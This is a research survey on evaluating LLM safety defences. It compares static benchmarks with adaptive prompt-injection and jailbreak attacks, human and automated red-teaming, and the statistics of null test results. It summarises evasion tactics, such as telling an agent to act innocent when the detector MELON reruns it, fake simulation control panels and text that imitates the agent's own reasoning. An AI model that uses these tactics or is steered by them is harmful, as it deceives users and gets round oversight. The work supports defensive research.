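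AdvBench and HarmBench specify the attacker's goals but not the wording of the attack, so researchers can also use those goals in adaptive attacks. Tests that fix the wording as well become outdated fastest.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences in October 2025 and presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of workplace and travel tasks for AI agents. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

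| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
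| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Search | At least 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
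| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The attack budgets were modest for a determined attacker. The evolutionary search could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 AgentDojo test cases, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Reinforcement learning ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. The gradient attack was standard GCG, which the team used only on RPO.

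People were the fourth kind of attacker. More than 500 entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections in a web form, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their text. A successful injection earned 5,000 points minus one per token, and the shortest in each challenge won $200, so contestants had reason to keep working after their first success. They didn't know which defences they faced, if any, but they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the automated search, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The people had an advantage because many of them worked on each scenario, while the search got a single run.

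The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly what the static attacks missed. AgentDojo's standard injection never worked on this model, with or without any of the seven defences tested. The search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and 47% to 81% of the time against the defended ones. A tester who used only the static attack would have given all eight systems the same perfect score. The static test was less misleading on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the standard injection succeeded 30% of the time and the search succeeded every time.

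These results don't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injections could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems can handle only some tasks. The filters that the team tested also made agents less useful. With Protect AI's filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

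### Should the attacker know the defence?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should face attackers who know how it works and have plenty of computation. The principle goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. A defence that works only while its design is secret fails once someone leaks or guesses the design. The team therefore gave its reinforcement-learning attackers the methods section of each defence's paper.

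Keeping MELON's design secret from the attacker stopped some attacks, but most still succeeded. MELON detects prompt injections by running the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarize what it has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes that action to an injection. Nasr and colleagues reached a 76% success rate without telling the attacker about this design, because some injections happened to work only in the real run. When the attacker was told the design, it soon began adding an instruction to behave innocently if the task was a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

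A company's safeguards may benefit more from secrecy than a published defence does, because outsiders have to learn how they work by sending queries that can get their accounts banned. But if the safeguards are tested against an attacker who already knows this, the results still hold after the details leak.

The conclusion of Nasr and colleagues depends less on knowledge of the defence and on computation than critics might suppose. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) objects that their attacks need immense computation, adjustment by hand for each defence, and proprietary models. That is a fair description of the reinforcement-learning attacker, which started from a closed model with no safety training, but it fits the search attack poorly. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before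 its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

### Why fixed prompts miss failures

Jain and colleagues measured how an attacker's success rate grows when it can learn from its failures. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model does a job, such as reviewing vendors or drafting replies to support tickets, while an attacker controls part of what it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw the defender's earlier replies, but the defender started afresh each round.

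| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at round 15. Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0% in their ICML abstract.

The size of the gap is partly due to the study's design. The team revised its scenarios in part so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. The one-round figure also measures an attacker's first attempt, and a benchmark of carefully chosen attacks might succeed more often.

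More rounds give an attacker both more tries and more information, so Jain and colleagues separated the two effects. In three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers with the same 15 tries but no memory of them won none. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. A static benchmark is like the attacker without memory, because its prompts can't change in response to what the target does.

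Defenders can learn from a static benchmark. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers all trained models on collections of adversarial examples so that they would also resist new attacks. Image researchers had tried this years earlier, and Nasr and colleagues point out that it gave real robustness only when training kept searching for new attacks on the current model. Small changes to a known attack can defeat training on a fixed set of examples. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler broke both released Circuit Breakers models every time by making three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation.

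A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, which can happen by accident. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination inflates scores, and that most of the useful information then comes from the few items that are still hard and have not leaked. A model trained on a safety benchmark's prompts might learn to refuse them as worded but still answer the same requests when they are rephrased.

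Benchmarks also saturate. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use this term for a benchmark whose best models score near the ceiling and too close together to tell apart. With $s_1$ and $s_5$ as the highest and fifth-highest scores, and $\text{SE}$ as the uncertainty in the difference between them, their index is

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right].$$

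A benchmark's score is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, and older benchmarks tended to score higher.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a benchmark with $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. For a 400-item benchmark with scores of 99% and 97%, this gives an index of 0.81, but counting all 400 items gives 0.02. When they counted every item, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the overall order of the benchmarks changed little.

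The 60 benchmarks mainly test general ability, where a near-perfect score may mean that models have mastered the task. A near-perfect score on a set of known attacks may mean only that the attacks are out of date, as GPT-5 Mini's results show.

Yu and colleagues reviewed safety benchmarks and found that the conditions for all these problems were common. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 89% used fixed data, 81% covered only risks the designers had defined in advance, and 68% tested single exchanges. Only 34% stated which risks they left out. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative. Their ten recommendations include stating a benchmark's blind spots, adding open-ended methods such as automated attack search, grading the severity of harm, and recording exact model versions.

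They also suggest reading a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on risk in deployment. This holds for the worst case, because an attacker can always reuse the benchmark's most successful prompt. It can't hold for how often failures occur, because their own formula multiplies the failure rate by the share of users who make such requests, which is often tiny.

### Does the attacker's skill spoil the comparison?

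One argument for static tests is that an adaptive attack's score depends on the attacker as well as the model being tested. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, while GPT-5.4 won 5.4% against the same three defenders. Gemini was the weakest defender, or tied for weakest, against every attacker, so the defenders' ranking varied less than their scores.

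Rankings can change too. Limbach and colleagues tested several attacks on 60 harmful requests, allowing each attack 512 replies per request. Their targets included versions of Llama 3 8B with three kinds of defensive training.

| Attack | Circuit Breakers | Latent adversarial training | Continuous adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Inpainting | 32% | 17% | 12% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 13% | 22% | 42% |
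| IHO (the team's own) | 62% | 55% | 57% |

Circuit Breakers was the weakest of the three defences against inpainting, in which a model fills in a prompt to fit a compliant reply, but the strongest against Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The three defences differed little against IHO, the most effective attack. The rankings from the weaker attacks probably reflect which attack suits which defence more than they reflect the defences' worst cases.

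Rankings from static benchmarks also depend on the people who wrote or collected the prompts, though this is less visible. Those people had a certain amount of skill and usually had older models in mind. Giving every model the same prompts makes the comparison repeatable, but it doesn't remove this dependence.

A better comparison runs several attackers with equal budgets and reports each one's results separately. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) equalizes the number of queries when it compares related attacks. Jain and colleagues' three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they used three times as many battles.

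An average can hide differences that matter to a particular user, such as a company choosing a model to handle confidential sessions. Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar overall results as defenders. But in a follow-up with 60 battles per defender, Opus revealed a previous user's password or session secret in 30 battles, and GPT-5.4 did so in 6. Gemini did so in 3, but it accepted a paper because of forged review scores in 26 of 60 battles, an attack that never worked on Opus.

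### Compromises

One compromise is to collect attacks from people or programs that had feedback, then freeze them as a test set. *Gandalf the Red* released 279,000 prompts from players of an online game. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) gathered malicious emails from contestants who could see whether each attempt had worked, and the organizers strengthened the defences halfway through. These test sets are as easy to rerun as any benchmark, and their attacks are stronger than prompts written without a target to try them on.

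However, the attackers had developed their attacks using feedback from a particular model. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, 67% of the trials succeeded against the original model but only 12% against the other two. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 72% of the time, while attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 only 5% of the time and on Gemini itself 74% of the time. A benchmark built from the Gemini attacks would therefore make Gemini look about 14 times as vulnerable as GPT-5.4, but the ratio was less than two when attackers could adapt to each model. This makes a fixed set of attacks a good way to check whether a developer's fix for its own model still works, but a bad way to rank that model against others.

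Keeping the prompts private prevents direct contamination, but Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the matter. Even so, secrecy alone probably achieves little, because private prompts, like public ones, aren't adjusted in response to the target model's answers. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the prompts and scoring.

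A third option is to fix the attacker and its budget and let the attacker generate new prompts for each model. Researchers on image classifiers did this with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that made results from different papers much easier to compare. Limbach and colleagues want IHO to serve the same purpose for language models. IHO trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write attacks, using a judge's scores to separate better attempts from worse ones, and repeats the process with the improved attacker. It needs only the target's replies, so it can attack a complete system with its filters in place. On GLM-5.3-Flash, a hosted model with an undisclosed filter, it succeeded on up to 92.5% of requests within 128 attempts, compared with 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. Those rates come from an automatic judge, and they were lower when the team had a human rater check them.

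IHO is not yet a standard test that anyone can apply to any model. An attacker trained on one model did worse on models that were much more or much less robust than that one, so a fair test may require training a new attacker for each model. The researchers had also planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, even though they had a grant for red-teaming access.

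Nasr and colleagues warn developers against treating automated attacks as a target to beat. If developers trained their models to resist a standard attacker, someone would have to replace it with a stronger version. Testers would then have to rerun older models against the new version to compare their scores with those of newer models.

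## Human red-teaming compared with automated search

A standard automated attacker searches only for the kinds of failure its designers specified, which is one reason developers also ask people to attack their models. Advocates of human red-teaming argue that people change strategy when one approach fails, notice harms nobody listed in advance, and use what they know about the setting. Advocates of automation point out that a search can try far more inputs, run without breaks, and repeat the same test on the next model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual red-teaming as slow and dependent on skilled staff, and favours combining machine precision with human strategy. OpenAI says human exercises produce valuable attacks, but too few and too similar to train a robust model.

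### Conversations against single prompts

In 2024, the best-known evidence favoured human red-teamers over automated search. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024), experienced red-teamers working for Scale AI attacked four defences built on the small open model Llama 3 8B. They tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench through an ordinary chat window, with no access to weights or output probabilities. Each red-teamer had at most 30 minutes per behaviour. A second person started afresh if the first got only a partial answer, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected the result, so each behaviour could take up to 90 minutes of expert time. Reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier checked the apparent successes.

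Li and colleagues compared these results with six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, run at default settings, and counted a behaviour as broken if any of the six succeeded. On the three open defences, people's success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. On the fourth, a closed defence called CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of the behaviours. CYGNET's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures because the tests differed. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The team published a dataset of 537 jailbreak conversations containing 2,912 prompts.

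The comparison is seriously confounded because the people could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench behaviours took more than one turn, and one effective tactic depended entirely on coaxing the model towards the harmful answer step by step. The red-teamers might have managed some of these attacks in one message, but the study didn't test this. The results therefore don't separate the effect of human skill from the effect of the extra turns. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a follow-up that limits people to one turn. They also left out Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet public.

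Automated attackers can now hold conversations too. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists several, including Tempest and Siren, which automate multi-turn jailbreaks, and SEMA, which learns to carry them out without human-written strategies. A rerun of the Scale AI study could give such tools as many turns as the red-teamers had, so the 2024 gap is weak evidence about the best automated attackers of 2026.

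The study's warning that automated attacks can misrank defences is better supported. Automated attacks made CYGNET look more robust than Circuit Breakers, but human red-teamers succeeded more often against CYGNET. Some categories, such as harassment and bullying, were also harder for automated attacks than for people. A developer who compared defences using only automated attacks could therefore choose the one that people break more easily.

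Li and colleagues also found a limit to general red-teaming skill. They asked the same group to recover hazardous biology knowledge from a model trained to forget it. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work on 43 questions. People beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points, but they succeeded less often than in any of the HarmBench tests. They averaged more than five hours per question, so it is hard to attribute the whole lead to skill.

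### Who chooses to automate

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, appeared to show the opposite. It analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 players of Crucible, a public collection of hacking challenges from the security company Dreadnode. In a typical challenge, a player tries to make a model reveal a secret it has been told to protect. Players can type into a web page or send prompts from a program. Players who used any automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

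Players chose whether to automate, and automation appeared in 347 of about 6,600 pairings of a player with a challenge, or 5.2%. Players who wrote programs to attack a model probably had more technical skill than the average player and were more determined to finish. The manual group included many casual players. Half of all players made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41% never solved a challenge. Randomly assigning players to a method would have removed these differences.

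Another bias lowers automation's overall success rate. Players have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so they tend to automate the harder ones. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, which suggests that the mix of challenges doesn't explain the overall gap, but on many of them only a handful of players used automation.

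Mulla and colleagues had only the logs, so they also had to guess which sessions were automated. They began with simple rules, such as counting any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session of ten or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and two language models then helped sort the remaining sessions. Longer sessions were more likely to count as automated, so the label partly reflects persistence, which also gives players more chances to succeed.

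Automated sessions contained many more attempts than manual ones, though the difference was probably smaller than the paper reports. It gives averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. At 472.5 attempts each, the 868 sessions classed as automated would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the manual average of 8.0 is right, the automated average can be only about 70. That is still roughly nine times the manual average, so the success rates reflect the number of attempts as well as the method.

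In one automated session from the study, a program looking for a hidden database table failed 613 times. On the next attempt, it put a misspelled version of the table's name inside a code comment, and the model printed the table's contents while stating that it would not permit the request. In another challenge, a person succeeded in 12 attempts by asking the model to write a riddle about the secret but show only the answer. Manual solutions were generally faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones, partly because players rarely automate the easiest challenges.

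### What a crowd finds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Gray Swan's public contests, which ran for three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Each participant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email, a code file or part of a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. For example, an agent might mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read, then leave it out of a summary for the user.

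Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and Opus in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using text-based tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a computer screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues gave participants more information than most real attackers would have, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause, but participants had only one message in which to succeed. An earlier Gray Swan contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also included attacks over several turns, one of which got an agent to disclose another patient's medical records.

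A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios with only small changes in wording, and each of four families had a single author. In the largest family, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel. This approach worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If the person who wrote those attacks had not entered, the models might have looked noticeably safer. Because human red-teamers vary so widely in skill, a study that reports the average participant's results may greatly understate what the best one can do.

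For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that the crowd was running out of attacks. Reuse explains some of this growth, since participants could adapt an attack that worked in one scenario to the next. For some models, the count jumped around the time someone discovered a widely reusable template.

Attacks that beat the models hardest to break were also the most likely to work on other models. When the organizers replayed a sample of successful attacks, those that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Skilled red-teamers may therefore find more per hour by attacking a model that is hard to break.

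### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI used a replica of this contest to compare GPT-Red with human attackers. GPT-Red had not trained on the contest's scenarios or goals. It wrote new injections to replace the human ones, with GPT-5.1 as the target. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The 13% may be how often a typical human attack worked, since the technical paper on GPT-Red describes the human result as an average attack success rate. It is probably not the share of scenarios that the crowd could break. In the contest, that share was lowest for Opus, at 35%. GPT-Red could refine an attack on GPT-5.1 before submitting it, and the best human attack on each scenario might have come much closer to its result.

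The contestants had also made fewer attempts on GPT-5.1 than on the other models, and it was added only for the last part of the contest. Contestants could move freely between models and scenarios, so they did not have to keep working on a difficult one, whereas OpenAI ran GPT-Red on every scenario.

Feedback seems to account for much of GPT-Red's lead. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without trying it out, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still. The testing tool can return a full record of the target's actions, the target's token probabilities, and ratings from judge models. Human contestants could see how the agent responded and ask for a verdict, but this feedback was much less detailed.

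Training also helped. In a separate test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This is some evidence that automated attackers, like people, can change their approach when they get stuck, though it comes from three runs of each attacker on ten tasks.

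GPT-Red could also be inventive. The most successful strategy in Gray Swan's contest was to plant text that imitated the agent's own reasoning, and OpenAI's attackers discovered the same strategy during training. When OpenAI tested this strategy on GPT-5.1, the model resisted only 5.2% of the attacks. GPT-Red also worked systematically to extract a secret PIN, repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities into groups and using the target's replies to find the one containing the PIN.

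GPT-Red did far worse against GPT-5.6. Its success rate in the replicated contest fell below 4%, and only 0.05% of its direct injections, in which the attacker's message to the model tries to override the developer's instructions, worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. These low rates are unsurprising because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks on sets of strong attacks and unfamiliar scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, a large improvement on earlier models, though many attacks still worked.

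The original human attacks from the contest all failed on GPT-5.6. The automatic grader had marked one as a success, but an inspector overruled it. However, people wrote those attacks for older models. To find out how well people do against GPT-5.6, OpenAI would have to let them write new attacks on it, with feedback.

The contest also suited GPT-Red, which had less training on images and on the kind of multi-turn conversation in which Scale AI's red-teamers had done well. Wallace and colleagues themselves caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

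### Computation and expertise in the GPT-5.6 tests

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the company's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours, yet the AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours. These results alone do not show that a few experts outperformed the automated search.

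OpenAI's search found at least one universal jailbreak. OpenAI tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which the model may make hundreds of tool calls. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The 0% applies only to that attack, so it is consistent with AISI's discovery of other jailbreaks.

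| Tester | Method | Special view of the safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Optimization, reinforcement learning and search at test time | Not stated | Best attack fell from 10.0% to 0% on CyberGym after fixes |
| Four private companies | Human experts and automated tools | Monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | Weaknesses that OpenAI fixed before launch |
| AISI | Not stated | Monitor's reasoning, live labels and exact policy wording | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

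AISI's testers could see why the monitor had blocked a request and which policy applied, so they could work out what to change. The system card doesn't state whether OpenAI gave its search the same information. If OpenAI didn't, AISI's advantage may have come largely from better feedback, as GPT-Red's did in the replicated contest. The system card also doesn't describe the methods of AISI's testers, who may have used automated tools, as the private companies did.

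The testers may also have faced different systems. AISI worked in rounds, reporting jailbreaks that OpenAI then tried to fix before the next round. AISI's testers could build up knowledge of the safeguards this way, but attacks from one round might not work in the next. The four companies, many of whose staff had tested earlier OpenAI models, tested for more than a month from early June 2026 while OpenAI kept changing the system. The system card gives no dates for the automated search, so readers can't tell which of these changes were in place when it ran.

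The results also use different measures. OpenAI's 10.0% is the share of CyberGym tasks that the attack completed with every safeguard active. The system card gives no comparable rate for AISI. It reports only that some of the jailbreaks allowed long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that they appeared to preserve the model's abilities. AISI's reported successes are all in cyber misuse, so they don't show how its experts would have done against the biology safeguards.

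Even the two figures for effort are hard to compare, because OpenAI's GPU hours cover a whole campaign, while AISI's hours cover the development of one jailbreak and leave out years of practice. At $2 per GPU hour, OpenAI's search would cost about $1.4 million, far more than several hours of expert work. Comparing successes per dollar would require the total cost of both efforts and the number of distinct jailbreaks each found.

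The case shows that a very large automated search can miss important failures, but it can't show whether people are better than machines at finding jailbreaks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

### Hybrid methods

Developers can usually combine human and automated red-teaming. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes the company's use of manual, automated and mixed testing. In the most common hybrid, people choose a strategy and a program tries many versions of it. Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack was a simple example in which a person wrote the main template and random search found the suffix. FAR.AI's red-teamer similarly chose which building blocks to combine and left the testing to a program. The red-teamer's combinations were many times more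 likely than random ones to be universal jailbreaks, which is good evidence that human choices can make a search more efficient.

According to Wallace and colleagues, people can steer GPT-Red, a trained attacker, with a few example attacks or a general description of a strategy. A red-teamer with one promising idea could use GPT-Red to produce hundreds of variations, then read the results to decide what to try next.

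The division of work between people and automated search is not fixed. Beutel and colleagues separated choosing goals from writing attacks, and used language models for both. A model can list more possible harms than a person would have the patience to write, but it may omit the ones that matter most. Counting successful attacks on the listed goals doesn't show whether it has.

Direct evidence that combining manual and automated attacks works better than automation alone is weak. On Crucible, players who used only automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who mixed automated and manual sessions solved 63.1%. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend that people develop the strategy and programs explore it. Their data don't rule out that this approach works better, because the mixed group included anyone who had used both methods on the same challenge. A player who wrote a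 program only after failing by hand would be in this group, and had probably found the challenge hard.

People may be most useful for interpreting the results. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that because red-teaming has no standard measure of success, automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it. It compares the push for automation with what happened in content moderation, and warns that careless automation could leave people fewer opportunities to develop expertise. That would also weaken hybrid methods, which depend on people with enough practice to suggest good strategies.

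### What a fair comparison would hold equal

In a fair comparison, people and automated systems would attack the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, goals and judge. Both would have the same number of conversation turns, the same feedback and the same limit on attempts or cost. Researchers would assign attackers to targets at random to prevent the self-selection that makes the Crucible results hard to interpret.

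The number of attackers matters for the same reason as the number of attempts. About 140 people attacked each model in Gray Swan's contest. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would succeed. Comparing a whole crowd with one run of a search therefore favours people, as in Nasr and colleagues' contest. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-Red may have favoured the machine, by comparing the average person with a search that keeps the best of many drafts. Researchers could avoid both biases by reporting results for the average person, the best individual and the whole group, with equivalent figures for repeated runs of the search.

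No way of measuring the budget is neutral between human testers and automated search. A limit on queries favours people, who think between attempts, while a limit on hours favours a program that can send thousands of prompts in that time. Money is a better common unit if it includes wages, computation and the cost of training the attacker, but the comparison then depends on how often testers reuse the attacker. GPT-Red was very expensive to train, so it would be a poor way to test one model once. OpenAI has since used it on a series of models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios, which spreads the cost and shows how robustness changed. Repeating a human contest means recruiting people again, and differences between the entrants can be mistaken for changes in the models.

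The most common argument for human red-teaming, that people are better at noticing unforeseen harms, is almost untested. The studies with direct comparisons gave attackers their goals in advance (HarmBench behaviours, hidden secrets or specified harmful actions), so they measured how well people and machines achieve a known goal. Researchers would also need a separate test, which could give people and automated systems only a description of the product and its likely attackers. Experts who didn't know which side had found each failure could then rate how serious and unexpected it was.

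For estimating a model's worst case, the overlap between the failures found by people and those found by automated search matters more than which method found more. If each finds 20 failures and 19 are the same, using both adds only one failure to what either found alone. If only two are the same, a tester who used one method would miss 18 of the 38 known failures, possibly including the most harmful one.

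## What a failed search proves

A search that finds a jailbreak proves that one exists. If it finds nothing, the model may be robust or the search may have been too weak. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes this asymmetry for searches through a model's possible replies. Finding one harmful reply proves that the model can produce one, but a failed search rules out harmful replies only among those it covered. A failed search is still evidence of robustness, and testers can calculate how strong that evidence is if they know how the same search performs on other models.

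### The rule of three

The simplest null result comes from a fixed set of prompts. Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts independently from some source and the model gives a harmless reply to every one. If its true rate of harmful replies were $p$, a clean result like this would have probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

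The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to medical researchers in 1983.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set. If none of the replies are harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model at that bound would still give about 5,700 harmful replies to a million requests of the same kind.

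Even this bound holds only if the judge recognizes every harmful reply. Otherwise, the tester has to divide the bound by the judge's recall, the share of harmful replies it recognizes. In Gao's comparison of judges, recall ranged from 97% down to 6%, which would put the bound between 0.6% and 9.6%.

The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent, but many of AdvBench's are near-copies of each other. Under a standard correction from survey sampling, $n$ prompts count as roughly $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones, where $m$ is the average size of a family of similar prompts and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.1%.

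Drawing several replies to each prompt doesn't add prompts either. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported problems on 4 of 328 prompts after testers drew five replies to each. The card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640, so readers can estimate the share of risky prompts but not of harmful replies.

The most serious limit is that the bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. If a model fails only on inputs that the test's source almost never produces, it will pass the test, but an attacker can send only those inputs. GPT-5 Mini, for example, resisted AgentDojo's standard injection every time but not Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search.

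### Weighing a null result

Kaur's framework also covers adaptive attacks. It is a way to work out how far a null result should shift belief between two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe and that its risk is acceptable. A campaign is one complete attempt to break the model. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign finds harm if the model is unsafe, and $q_0$ the probability that it finds harm if the model's risk is acceptable. $q_0$ is rarely zero, because an acceptable model can still have flaws and a judge can raise false alarms.

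If $n$ independent campaigns all find nothing, that outcome had probability $(1-q_1)^n$ for an unsafe model and $(1-q_0)^n$ for an acceptable one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is unsafe change from $O_0$ to

$$O_1 = O_0\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}.$$

Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the weight of the null result in bits, where each bit halves the odds:

$$\text{weight} = n\,\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|.$$

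| Test that finds nothing | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Weight in bits | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| One campaign | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 | 9 |
| Five campaigns | 0.90 | 0.10 | 15.85 | 59,049 |
| Five campaigns | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2.92 | 7.6 |
| Any number of campaigns | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |

Each fixed prompt counts as a separate trial. Kaur chose all these rates to illustrate the formula; they are not measurements of any real attack.

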